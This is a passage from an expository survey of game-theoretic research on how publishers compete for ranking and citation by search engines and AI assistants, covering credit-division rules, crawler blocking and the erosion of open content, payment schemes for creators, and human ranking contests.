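The sites always stop moving under the linear rule because it creates a potential game. In such a game, whenever a publisher changes its page, a single function of all the pages, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that publisher's payoff. Here the potential is minus the sum, over both sites, of ½(1 − x)² + 0.6x². It starts at −1 and can't exceed −0.545, so if the sites ignore gains of 0.01 or less, they can make at most 45 moves. Winner-takes-all has no potential, because leapfrogging returns the sites to earlier positions through a series of profitable moves. Each of those moves would raise the potential,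 so it couldn't return to its earlier value.

A third option, the softmax rule, gives each page a weight of e^(−βd), where d is its distance from the target, and divides the credit in proportion to the weights. The number β controls how strongly the rule favours the closest page. At β = 0 all pages get equal shares, and at very high values the rule is close to winner-takes-all. In this example, the sites have an equilibrium at β/(β + 2.4).

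| Rule | Position of the two pages | Relevance of credited pages | Combined payoff of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all, steps of 0.1 | Never settles | 0.74 (average) | 0.58 (average) |
| Linear, slope ½ | 0.455 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.294 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.676 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.806 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Relevance here is 1 minus the squared distance from the target. The linear rule is stable, but it leaves both pages less than halfway to the target. The endless race gives readers slightly higher relevance on average, but only because the steps are large. With steps of 0.01, its average relevance falls to 0.67. A softmax rule with β = 5 or 10 is better for readers than either, but it leaves the sites worse off. When β is above about 25, a site would do better by returning to 0 than by competing, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

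### Ranking rules in theory and simulation

Madmon and colleagues simulated the game with two publishers in two dimensions, running it 500 times for each cost factor with random targets and initial documents. Every run settled under the linear and softmax rules, but most runs under winner-takes-all did not. In nearly all the winner-takes-all runs, the publishers either stayed put, because the one behind couldn't overtake in a single step, or went through the same cycle of leapfrogging and retreat as in the example.

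Winner-takes-all is the best rule for any fixed set of pages, since it always credits the most relevant one. But over many rounds, softmax with β at 5 or 10 gave readers more relevant pages. Competition between publishers sometimes brought pages almost to the target, but they didn't stay there.

The softmax results are unproven. Madmon and colleagues show that, among rules that divide credit in proportion to weights, only the one that ignores the pages and gives everyone an equal share creates a potential game. They also found four positions through which two publishers can cycle forever under softmax with β = 5. The linear rule does have a proof, but its slope can be at most 1 divided by the number of publishers, because with a steeper slope some shares could fall below zero.

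*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) proves a weaker kind of convergence for some proportional rules. It assumes that each publisher revises its page with an algorithm that has low regret compared with the best single page in hindsight. The result allows for many targets and for publishers with different cost factors, but it requires a page's weight to fall slowly near the target and at least as fast further away. Softmax weights do the opposite, so the result doesn't cover them. Where the result applies, the average of each publisher's pages over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, but the current page, which is the one readers see, may keep changing.

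### When the answer is made from the pages

In a ranking game, publishers edit their pages to get closer to a fixed target. An assistant's answer depends partly on the pages it retrieves, so publishers who edit their pages also change the answer. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, July 2026) adds this effect to the game.

A publisher's payoff is still its share of the credit minus the cost of moving from its initial document. But its share now depends on how close its page is to the answer, which the model represents as

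y = α × (average of the k pages closest to the question) + (1 − α) × z

The point z represents the information already in the language model, and α is the weight the assistant gives to retrieved pages. If α is 0 and z is the question itself, the game is the same as the earlier ranking game.

Treating an answer as the average of its sources is a simplification that makes proofs possible. If one page gives a battery life of 30 hours and another gives 40, a sensible assistant reports both figures or picks one, rather than answering 35. The model is more plausible for an answer's emphasis and wording than for its facts.

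If there are only two publishers and the answer is the average of their pages, both pages are always equally far from the answer. Each publisher gets half the credit whatever it writes, so neither has a reason to edit until a third publisher joins.

Winner-takes-all can also fail here by keeping sites from ever settling on what to write. Suppose three sites all prefer to write at 0.5 but are currently at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the answer is the average of the three. The page at 0.6 matches the answer and gets all the credit. The first site can take the credit by moving to 0.65, midway between the other two, because the average is then also 0.65. The second site responds by moving to 0.675, midway between 0.65 and 0.7, and the third by moving to 0.6625. The pages become almost identical, but each move transfers the full credit to the site that made it. Dekel and colleagues prove that this can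 go on forever, with the moving site gaining more than 0.75 each time. They also construct games that have no equilibrium under this rule.

Softmax can cycle too if it favours the closest page strongly enough. In one of their constructions, the question is at 1 and the answer is the average of the two closest pages. One site writes at 1 and stays there, while two others prefer 0. With a cost factor of 0.6 and a very high β, the cycle can run as follows:

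1. The second site moves to 0.4 to get its page into the answer, which raises its payoff from 0.33 to 0.40.
2. The third site moves to 0.7 and takes its place, which raises its own payoff from about 0 to 0.21.
3. The second site gives up and returns to 0.
4. The third site no longer has a rival for the place, so it also returns to 0, where its payoff is 0.33.

Publishers again leapfrog each other, this time for a place in the answer. A rule that divides credit gradually doesn't prevent this, because retrieval still has a sharp cut-off.

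### Why it matters how many pages the answer uses

With linear credit, the result depends on whether the answer draws on every publisher's page. If it does (k = n, the number of publishers), Dekel and colleagues prove that the game has a potential function and that better-response dynamics always end.

When every page contributes to the answer, each publisher in effect wants its page to be close to the information already in the model, to its own initial document and to every other publisher's page. Closeness between two pages is mutual, so when one publisher moves its page toward another's, a single function, called a potential, can record the change for both.

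If the answer uses only the closest few pages, that symmetry disappears, because only the pages in the answer shift the point to which the assistant compares every page. Dekel and colleagues give an example of a cycle of eight moves, with three sites and an answer that averages two pages. The two sites near the question move the answer from one side to the other, and the third site jumps between 0 and 1 to stay close to it. Each move benefits the site that makes it, so the cycle can repeat forever.

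The third site gets credit in this cycle even though its page never contributes to the answer while it is at 0 or 1. Real assistants may be stricter, since the OpenAI model that Chen and Koudas tested cited only pages it had retrieved. The proof shows that linear credit has no general guarantee when k is less than n, but this cycle may be rare in practice.

The condition for stability is hard to meet on the open web, where an assistant reads a tiny fraction of the available pages. It is easier to meet in a narrow field with a few specialist publishers, or when an assistant draws on a fixed set of sources.

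### The trade-off between stability and usefulness

Dekel and colleagues also ran simulations with five publishers in two dimensions, using a cost factor of 0.5 and 500 runs for each setting. The question and the initial documents were random. In each round, one publisher that could gain by editing its document made the most profitable edit from a fixed list of directions and distances. A run counted as settled if, within 1,000 rounds, no publisher could gain more than a millionth from any listed edit. Results for runs that didn't settle are averages over the last 900 rounds.

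The game almost never settled under winner-takes-all credit. It settled in every run under both linear credit and softmax credit with β = 1 when the answer used all five pages, but less often when the answer used fewer.

Winner-takes-all, the unstable rule, often served readers better than the two stable rules. With all five pages in use, its answers were closer to the question, and the pages it credited were closer to the answer. But when answers were made entirely from publishers' pages (α = 1), they were less relevant under winner-takes-all than under the stable rules. Publishers did much worse under winner-takes-all because they made large changes to their pages to win credit.

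Part of the advantage for readers comes from how the model measures it. Citation relevance is an average weighted by credit, so a rule that gives all the credit to the closest page automatically scores near the maximum. The relevance of the answer is a fairer test, but the value of k that made answers most relevant was not the one that made the game most stable. Using two pages instead of one improved the answers, and using more than two made them worse because less relevant pages came in, while stability was best with all five.

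Different values of β may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the earlier ranking simulations, in which softmax was better for readers than winner-takes-all. Softmax did better there with β at 5 or 10, while Dekel and colleagues used 1 for their main comparison and tested nothing above 2. In the two-publisher example, too, the race beats softmax at β = 1 but loses to it at β = 5. Dekel and colleagues therefore show that an unstable rule can be better for readers than a stable rule that rewards relevance weakly. Whether it also beats a stable rule that rewards relevance more strongly is an open question for generated answers.

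The best rule depended on how much weight the researchers gave to publishers' payoffs. Winner-takes-all was best when that weight was small, softmax when publishers' payoffs mattered most, and linear credit when the weights were more even. The differences between the rules shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the simulations don't show how large the trade-off would be for a working assistant.

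### Several queries at once

All these games involve a single question, but an assistant may break one question into many queries. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, study publishers who each want one page to rank first for as many queries as possible. Each publisher divides its page's emphasis among the queries. A page's score for a query rises with its emphasis on that query until the emphasis reaches p, then falls, as when a page repeats the same words too often.

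Suppose a page scores best on a query when it gives that topic a share p of its emphasis. With one query, an equilibrium always exists, since every publisher can give the topic exactly that share. With two publishers and m queries, where m is more than two, an equilibrium exists only if p is at most 1/(m − 1). For example, two headphone sites might compete on three queries, about noise, comfort and battery life. If p is 40%, both sites can settle on pages that give 40% to each of two topics and 20% to the third. If p is 60%, there is no equilibrium, because a page can't give 60% to each of two topics, so its rival can always find a split that beats it.

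More generally, with n publishers and m queries, where m is greater than n, an equilibrium exists only if p is at most 1/⌈2m/n − 1⌉ (the brackets mean rounding up). If there are at least as many publishers as queries, an equilibrium always exists because publishers can specialize. An assistant that runs more queries per question could therefore make competition less stable, unless it also brings in more publishers.

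Even when an equilibrium exists, publishers may not find it. Nachimovsky and Raiber give an example with two publishers, three queries and a peak of one half, in which both publishers always choose the page that wins the most queries. After three rewrites, they are back where they began with their roles reversed. In one rewrite, the second publisher changes its emphasis on the three queries from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which beats its rival's 0.3, 0.4 and 0 on every query. But its emphasis on the third query is now only 0.1, and the rival then overtakes it there.

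### Rewarding pages that differ

An assistant could also choose sources that complement one another. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) examined two established ways to diversify search results. They assumed that a publisher's payoff equals the value its page adds for the reader.

The ranking method xQuAD favours pages that cover aspects of a query that higher-ranked pages have neglected. Once publishers respond to it, however, it can make their pages more alike. If half of readers care about price and half about sound quality, for example, every publisher does best by covering both equally, whatever the others write. The same page is best for every publisher whenever readers' interests are spread symmetrically around their average. If interests are asymmetric, there may be no equilibrium.

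The second method, xMMR, penalizes pages for resembling those already chosen. An identical copy earns nothing, so publishers can't all settle on publishing identical pages. With two publishers, there is always an equilibrium, in which their pages differ, but with three there may be none.

Reinman and colleagues propose instead to fill each position with the page that adds the most value for the reader, given the pages above it. Because this score is also the publisher's payoff, an equilibrium always exists. All their simulated runs reached one. The pages in equilibrium always differ if readers value only what is new, but if readers value coverage, symmetric interests still lead every publisher to write the same page.

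Ties matter in this result, and the method breaks them in a fixed order, which could reflect something like a site's reputation. In the equilibrium constructed in the proof, the first publisher in that order writes the page that readers value most, the second writes the best addition to it, and so on. Such a rule could keep citations varied while still reserving the best position for an established site.

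### What publishers know about the rule

Most of these models assume that publishers know both the target and the ranking rule. Madmon and colleagues defend this assumption for narrow fields, where experts know what their readers want. The assumption is less plausible for an assistant whose queries vary from one answer to the next. The linear ranking rule requires publishers to know the least, because each can find its best page without knowing anything about its rivals. When publishers don't know the rule, they can copy whatever ranked highest before, as students did in ranking contests. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether publishers with less information would produce a more stable web.

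The models also assume that the operator keeps the assistant's rule fixed. In an equilibrium under linear credit, the operator can often serve current readers better by breaking the rule. Suppose one of the two headphone sites prefers to write at 0.5 instead of 0. The sites then settle at 0.727 and 0.455, and the linear rule gives 39% of the credit to the less relevant page. The average relevance of the credited pages is 0.84. If the operator switched to winner-takes-all, the average would rise to 0.93 until the sites responded, but the switch would restart the race. So the operator has a reason to change the rule even though the publishers are in equilibrium. As with the optimal policy in performative prediction, the operator has to commit to a rule that looks wrong when judged on current pages.

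In Xu, Guo and Xiong's *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (2026), the assistant can change its defences after each round in which publishers rewrite their pages. It compares the old and new versions, infers what the publishers are doing and penalizes it. If good pages tend to have the same features as manipulative ones, a penalty also hurts the good pages, so the assistant's best response is a weaker penalty or none. The process can then stall at a point where publishers have little reason to improve their pages and the assistant barely discourages manipulation. The proof covers only small changes around such a point.

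Xu and colleagues also simulated five rounds on shopping questions. An automated tool rewrote pages to win citations from an assistant that had a standard warning about manipulation. The rewritten pages became worse than the originals and accumulated unsupported claims.

### Whether publishers can edit by small steps

The case against winner-takes-all depends on publishers being able to get slightly ahead of one another. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) reach the opposite conclusion for authors who choose a topic and write about it with a fixed level of skill. In their model, winner-takes-all always leads to an equilibrium, while other rules may not.

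Suppose three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of readers. Author A's quality on topics 1, 2 and 3 is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and author B's is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. If both write about topic 2, they tie and reach 15% of readers each. B gains by switching to topic 1, which reaches 50%. A then has topic 2 and its 30% to itself, and neither author gains by switching again. If the authors instead care about clicks, which also depend on quality, A prefers topic 3 and settles there, while B stays on topic 1. Neither author can win a topic by slightly improving their quality, because skill doesn't change from one round to the next.

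Real publishers do some of both. A headphone site can adjust its wording in minutes, and AI tools make that easier, but it can't acquire a laboratory in small steps. Winner-takes-all competition is therefore more likely to cause endless rewriting when pages differ mainly in presentation than when they differ in what their authors know or have measured.

Under the distance measure, every move toward the target also counts as a gain for the reader. A site that tests more headphones and one that invents its results could publish pages that map to the same point. The models therefore don't distinguish improvement from gaming, and the measured benefit to readers may be only a closer match to the question.

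### A changing number of publishers

Each game has a fixed number of publishers, and that number affects the results. With n publishers, the slope of the linear rule can't exceed 1/n, so each publisher has less to gain from moving as n grows. In the headphone example, where two sites settle at 0.455, five would settle at 0.25 and ten at 0.14. A rule that gives two publishers a weak incentive to answer the reader's question gives ten almost none. In simulations by Dekel and colleagues with up to ten publishers, the time to settle also grew in proportion to the number of publishers.

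In these games, publishers always share one full unit of credit, and a publisher can avoid all costs by returning to its initial document. Running a site costs nothing in itself, so no publisher has a reason to close its site, however small its share. Publishers also cannot block the assistant or put their pages behind a paywall, and studying those choices requires a different kind of model.

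## Models of publishers who write less or close their sites

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models publisher choices that the ranking games rule out. Each publisher decides whether assistants may read its pages, and the amount of new writing depends on what publishers still earn from visits. Peyronnet treats the pages open to crawlers as a commons, like a fishery that many boats use and nobody pays to restock. A publisher closes its site by blocking the crawlers. It can still write for its own readers, but assistants lose access to its work.

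### Staying open or closing

The extraction rate, e, is the share of a page's value that an assistant keeps without sending a visit back. It is 0 for a search engine that sends every reader to the page and 1 for an assistant whose readers never click.

Publishers differ in quality θ, which runs from 0 to 1. An open publisher earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the revenue per unit of quality from full search traffic. A closed publisher earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is the cost of closing, which is the same for every publisher. Peyronnet assumes that κ < ω < r.

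A publisher stays open as long as r(1 − e)θ is at least ωθ − κ. As extraction rises, this condition fails first for the best publisher, with θ = 1, when e passes the opt-out threshold:

e_out = 1 − (ω − κ)/r

Suppose r is 1, ω is 0.6, κ is 0.1, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold extraction rate is then 0.5. Above 0.4, subscriptions pay more per unit of quality than search does, but up to 0.5 the difference does not cover any publisher's closing cost. Beyond 0.5, only publishers with a quality of at most κ/(ω − r(1 − e)) keep their sites open. At an extraction rate of 0.8 that limit is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so three quarters of publishers have closed their sites, and the average quality of the open sites has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

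Peyronnet calls this adverse selection. Everyone can see quality here, and the best publishers leave because they have a better option. In the textbook case, good sellers leave a market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones. A headphone laboratory can charge members for its measurements, as RTINGS does, but a site that rewrites press releases has nothing to charge for, so the assistant is left with rewritten press releases.

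The order in which publishers close depends on the closing cost being fixed. If it rose in proportion to quality, θ would cancel out of the comparison and all publishers would close at the same extraction rate. Real closing costs are probably a mixture of the two. Building a subscription service is partly a fixed cost, but Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, estimate that large news publishers lost about 7% of their visits after blocking AI crawlers, and a percentage loss grows with the size of the site. The pattern of blocking fits the prediction. Peyronnet cites measurements that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with 10% of the top million, and that restrictions are most common among high-quality media. However, popular sites may also block more often because they have more staff to think about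 crawlers.

### How the open web shrinks

Besides this dilution of quality, Peyronnet includes two other effects of extraction. Depletion means that open publishers earn less and so pay for less new writing. Decay means that publishers move from durable reference pages, which assistants extract most easily, to live data and other material that soon goes out of date. Together they determine how N, the volume of usable open content, changes over time:

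dN/dt = n(e) N (1 − N/K) − λ(e) N

The renewal rate n(e) is proportional to the total income of open publishers, so it falls when visits fall and falls further when the best publishers close. K is the most content the web can support, given limits such as readers' attention. The depreciation rate λ(e) is the share of existing value that expires per unit of time, and it rises with extraction.

The erosion threshold is the extraction rate at which n(e) equals λ(e). Below it, the volume settles at K(1 − λ/n). Above it, content expires faster than publishers replace it, however little is left, so the open web shrinks toward zero. The remaining values come from Peyronnet's numerical example, where n(e) is 0.6 with no extraction and λ(e) is 0.05 + 0.1e. With the closing cost of 0.1, they give the following results.

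| Extraction rate | Highest quality still open | Average quality of open publishers | Long-run volume, share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0% |

The erosion threshold is about 0.56, so most of the collapse happens within a narrow band just after the best publishers start to leave. Those publishers earned most of the money that paid for open writing, so the publishers still open at 0.8 can't sustain the open web.

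In Peyronnet's example, a closing cost of 0.3 raises the opt-out threshold to 0.70 and the erosion threshold to about 0.74. Making it easier to close would lower these thresholds and bring the collapse nearer. Google's new opt-out from its AI features could have this effect, unless publishers use it to negotiate payment and stay.

The extinction result also depends on assuming that new writing is proportional to the volume that already exists. This makes sense for fish, which need other fish to breed, but someone can review a microphone without any other reviews existing. If new writing depended only on publishers' income and the room left under K, the volume at an extraction rate of 0.8 would settle at about 5% of capacity instead of zero. That would still be a severe loss, but there would be no threshold beyond which the open web disappears.

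Publishers may also write less for a reason outside this model. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) consider creators who use AI tools that draw on other creators' work. For example, a site that tests more headphones improves its rivals' reviews as well as its own. The rivals can put in less effort and rely on the tool, and the first site has less reason to keep testing.

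So far, the evidence for depletion is weak. Zhao and Berman studied news publishers between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and that of AI Overviews in May 2024, and found no fall in newsroom job postings relative to other roles. Publishers didn't produce more text, but the number of interactive elements on their pages rose 68% relative to retail sites. This resembles the shift away from easily extracted formats, though an interactive page doesn't necessarily become outdated faster than a plain one. The study period also ended just as Google began to answer many more searches itself.

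Nobody has measured the extraction rate. It combines lost visits, captured value and the pressure that publishers respond to, so a single figure can't show how close the web is to either threshold. For example, Peyronnet cites a 15% fall in daily visits to Wikipedia articles exposed to AI Overviews, which measures only lost visits.

### Why competing assistants extract more

A single assistant that optimizes for its long-run results stays below the erosion threshold, because it would otherwise destroy its own sources. With several assistants, each bears the full loss from its own restraint but gets only part of the benefit, since its rivals use the same pages. In Peyronnet's example, one assistant chooses an extraction rate of 0.54, two choose 0.62, five choose 0.69 and fifty choose 0.72. As more join, the rate approaches the threshold of 0.74 and the total value they get from the web approaches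 zero.

The proof requires each further increase in extraction to destroy at least as much long-run value as the last. This condition holds in Peyronnet's example. It fails when the closing cost is 0.1, because the steepest losses then come as soon as the best publishers start leaving. The incentive to free-ride on others' restraint remains, but the theorem no longer guarantees an orderly approach to the threshold.

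Assistants do more damage when they maximize only the quality of today's answers. Such an assistant gains nothing by keeping its extraction below the opt-out threshold, because the average quality of open publishers doesn't change until extraction reaches that point. In Peyronnet's example, when there are seven or more of these assistants, each does best by extracting everything, whatever the others do.

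Measuring readers' satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem. Peyronnet assumes that readers always prefer a fuller answer if the web stays the same, but shows that the rate that serves them best in the long run is no higher than the one a single far-sighted assistant would choose. An operator who compares fuller and shorter answers based on current pages will see readers prefer the fuller ones at every step. As in performative prediction, the test leaves out the pages that will exist later because of the policy.

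### Paying for access or for use in an answer

An assistant can pay publishers for lost visits. Suppose it extracts 0.8 in the example with a closing cost of 0.1, and pays open publishers 0.3 per unit of quality. Each publisher then earns 0.5θ, which is at least what it would earn by closing, so none of them closes. If publishers spend the payments on new writing as they would spend income from visits, the long-run volume is 57% of capacity instead of zero. A flat fee of 0.3 per publisher would also keep everyone open, but it would cost twice as much, because average quality is only 0.5 and the worst sites would receive as much as the best.

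Payment doesn't remove the problem of competition between assistants because, as Peyronnet points out, each one would still gain by extracting more from pages that its rivals help to pay for.

An AI company may pay a publisher for access to its pages or for their use in answers. Under pay-per-crawl, a publisher charges whenever a crawler fetches a page, whether or not the page contributes to an answer. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, tested ways to set the price on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology publisher. A language model read the articles and sorted them by features that seemed to make them valuable, such as detailed specifications of expensive graphics cards. Setting prices by these features raised simulated revenue on articles held back for testing to $264, from $160 with one price for everything. No crawler actually paid,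 so Archer and colleagues assumed that an AI company would pay 0.4 cents for each time crawlers had fetched an article for free. Demand could be very different once AI companies have to pay.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying publishers for each fact or piece of commentary used in an answer. This comes closest to payment for citation, and it requires a rule for dividing the money when several publishers report the same fact.

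### Revenue shares that lead every creator to take part

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, ask how much of its AI revenue a platform must pay out before every creator agrees to let the AI use their work. The platform could be YouTube or a news service, for example, and the AI could train on the work or summarize it. Creators choose how good to make their work and how much of it to share with the AI. The AI's quality is α times the total quality of the shared work, and users divide their attention between the creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform pays a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to what they contributed.

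For a given quality of work, creators gain by sharing when ρ exceeds the fraction of attention they would keep by withholding. Sharing strengthens the AI, which then takes attention from everyone, and creators with large audiences have the most to lose. Suppose one site has a quality of 6 and four others have a quality of 1 each, with α at 0.5. If the rest share, the large site keeps 50% of attention by withholding, while a small one would keep about 7%. A platform that pays out 20% (ρ = 0.2) therefore gets the small sites' work but not the large site's.

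If the platform pays out all its AI revenue, every creator shares their content with it. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that even a low payout is enough when there are many creators with broadly similar production costs, so that each has a small audience.

Creators who agree to share may still end up worse off. With ten equal sites, α at 0.5 and a payout of 20%, each site earns 10% of the platform's total revenue if nobody shares. A site that shares alone earns 10.5%, so each has a reason to start. If all ten share, each earns 7.3%. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare the effect to the prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are best for each person leave everyone worse off.

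A low payout also weakens the incentive to do good work. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that total quality rises with ρ when creators have identical costs. In their simulations, a more powerful AI lowered the payout needed to get everyone to share, but the payout that earned the platform most was higher. These results assume that people come to the platform for its human-made work, so the platform loses traffic when creators do less. An assistant whose users come for its answers would lose traffic later, or not at all.

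### Rewarding scarce work without detecting AI

Payments based on volume could reward creators for submitting large amounts of AI-generated work. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, looks for a payment scheme that avoids this when the platform can't tell who used AI. Each creator can make one item by hand, at a cost, or generate one for free. The generative model serves some tastes much better than others, so AI-generated items crowd some areas and are scarce in others, where each item earns more. The platform pays a flat bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold, so the bonus goes to items in the less crowded areas.

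Suppose two groups of users are the same size, and the model aims 90% of its output at one of them. Making an item by hand costs 1, and an item earns its creator 1 when supply matches demand. Without a bonus, 95% of creators use the model, and the other group gets 14% of the items. With a bonus of 0.41 for items that earn at least 1.5, 86% of creators use the model, and that group gets 22%.

Chaimanowong proves that lowering the threshold and adding a matching bonus always increases users' engagement, but it may not increase the platform's profit. In this two-group example, even a tiny bonus pays for itself only if the platform keeps more than about 64% of revenue, and Chaimanowong puts the usual commission at 30 to 45%. A platform with a smaller share earns too little from the extra engagement to cover the bonuses.

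If the bonus is too large, there may be no equilibrium. When few creators work by hand, their revenue per item is above the threshold, and the bonus attracts others to work by hand too. Once enough have joined, revenue per item falls below the threshold and the bonus disappears. An assistant's operator could reward scarce information similarly, but would first need to work out how much each source earned from an answer that combined several.

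### Payment for training data

A model can learn from a page without citing it or sending it readers, so payment for training can support creators who have lost their audience. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that these payments can also cause creators to lose their audience.

One paper models a platform, such as the stock-photo service Shutterstock, that sells creators' work alongside output from an AI trained on it. The platform sets one price for creators' work and another for AI output. It has two creators, one better than the other, and a creator who leaves takes their training data with them. Without payment for data, the weaker creator stays only if sales cover the costs of taking part. The platform wants the data, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales.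 If the platform has to share its AI revenue, the creator's share covers those costs instead, and the platform can raise the price of creators' work and move buyers to the AI.

The table shows the calculation for one of their examples, in which the creators' qualities are 0.7 and 0.4 and the platform pays out 30% of the revenue it shares.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
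| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI output | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker creator's share of sales | 5% | 0% |
| Stronger creator's share of sales | 35% | 7.5% |
| AI's share of sales | 60% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Platform's profit | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both columns. Both creators earn more despite displacement, which here means lost sales. Buyers are worse off because creators' work costs more and the AI's price equals the full value of its output to them. The platform also earns less in this example, so it would pay only if the law required it.

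The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. If the platform had permanent rights to past work and needed nothing new, it would have less reason to protect anyone's sales, whether or not it paid creators. The result also depends on how the platform divides the money. With equal shares, the weaker creator stays even if their work adds little to the AI, but payment by contribution may not be enough to keep them. Luo and colleagues hold the quality of creators' work fixed, and leave open whether payment would sustain new work as AI improves.

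This result doesn't carry over directly to citation, because an assistant decides how prominently to show links to the sites it cites but doesn't set their prices. An assistant that needs fresh pages has some reason to send its sources enough visits to keep them open, and a payment that kept them open could weaken that reason.

Luo and colleagues fix the creators' share of revenue in advance, whereas Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, in *Market Design for AI* (2026), let a dominant AI company set the price of training data. They find that the company pays too little to support the best level of creative effort. The shortfall is largest for the most original creators, because the company prefers data that represent what most people produce. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to their contribution. They show that this restores the right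 incentives, assuming the intermediary knows what everyone contributes.

*Good Question!* (2026) reports that Peukert and colleagues found that contributors to the photo site Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures were included in a dataset for training AI. This supports the assumption that a platform risks losing material when it uses creators' work for training, but it is not known how much a platform would have to pay creators to persuade them to stay.

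## Ranking contests with human and AI authors

Since 2017, researchers at the Technion have run contests in which authors write a short text for a search query, see how it ranks against rival texts, and revise it for the next round. Unlike the publishers in most of the game models, the authors don't know the ranking rule. The organisers control the rule, so they can change it and measure how the writing changes.

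### Copying past winners

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of these contests, held with 52 students in a university course about search. The contest used 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Usually five students competed on each query for eight rounds, writing texts of up to 150 words. Students earned exam credit for ranking high, and after every round they could read the rival texts and see their ranks. The ranking rule, which was hidden from the students, combined 25 measures of a text, such as how many of the query's words it contained and how varied its vocabulary was.

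Winning texts scored about the same on these measures throughout the contest. The scores of texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning moved gradually toward the winners' scores, from above or below. Researchers call this herding, which means copying the features of whatever ranked highest before.

Copying makes sense when rankings are the only evidence about the ranking rule. Suppose a page that uses the word "headphones" six times outranks a page that uses it twice, and the two are otherwise alike. If there is one best number of uses, and scores fall steadily on either side of it, the best number must be more than two. The losing author can gain only by moving in the winner's direction. Raifer and colleagues prove that moving toward the last winner minimizes an author's worst-case regret under rules of this shape. Their actual rule was more complicated, but the students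 didn't know that.

The evidence for copying comes from texts that went on to win, which weakens it. The same rule picked every winner, so these texts were likely to resemble earlier winners on whatever the rule measured, even if their authors hadn't copied. Raifer and colleagues also trained a program to predict which losing text would win next, using only how the texts had changed and how closely they resembled the last winner. It classified 88% of texts correctly, compared with 75% for a guess that every text would lose. This shows that resemblance helped authors win, but not how many were trying to copy.

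The share of texts that judges found relevant to the query also fell over the eight rounds. Herding may not be the main reason, because from the second round the organisers rewarded texts for differing from a sample answer they had given everyone. This reward produced variety, but students also responded to it by adding noise and irrelevant material.

### Planting a winner

Goren and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, tested copying more directly by choosing what authors saw in first place. They ran 240 contests of five rounds with 100 students, again with texts of up to 150 words. Each contest had only two students, who didn't know that the other texts came from the 2017 contests or from the researchers.

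In 150 contests, the researchers wrote a text and put it first regardless of its score. The table shows the four kinds of planted text, with examples for the query "barbados", which stood for a question about the island's history.

| Planted text | Example | How students' texts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one sub-topic | The design of the flag | Moved closer to that sub-topic than to one the researchers hadn't promoted |
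| Very short | Two sentences on the island's size | Became much shorter until round four |
| Avoids the query's words | Calls the island "Bimshire" | Used fewer query words for the first few rounds |
| Doesn't answer the question | Two pirates | Became much less relevant |

In another 60 contests, the researchers planted nothing and instead biased the rule to favour texts whose wording resembled documents on one sub-topic. The remaining 30 contests were a control group with neither intervention.

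Some features changed even in the control group, where no text was planted. Its texts became slightly shorter, used more of the query's words and moved moderately closer to both sub-topics. Their relevance fluctuated but ended near where it began. In the groups with planted text, texts shrank far more when the planted text was short (30 words on average, compared with 133 for the sample answers). They used fewer of the query's words at first when the planted text avoided them, and their relevance declined sharply when it didn't answer the question.

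When the planted text covered one sub-topic, students' texts became much less relevant to the original question by round three and only partly recovered, whereas under the biased rule their relevance ended almost where it had started. The biased rule shifted students' wording toward the promoted sub-topic more than planting did, but judges found the texts significantly more relevant to that sub-topic than to the other one only when a text had been planted. A likely reason is that students who could read a good example learned what to write about, while those who had only the biased rankings learned which words to use.

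The students were taking a search course and knew that search engines favour texts containing query words. They still removed those words when the top text had none, then began to restore them in the last round or two. Goren and Tennenholtz suggest that the copies had dropped in the ranking because the real rule still favoured query words. This correction, which began within five rounds, depended on the planted text misrepresenting the rule. If a rule really does favour short texts, each new ranking gives writers more evidence that shortening works.

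Goren and Tennenholtz point out that search engines have no reason to mislead authors on purpose. But a ranking rule can have an accidental bias, and a publisher who reaches first place can influence what its rivals write.

### Herding as an information cascade

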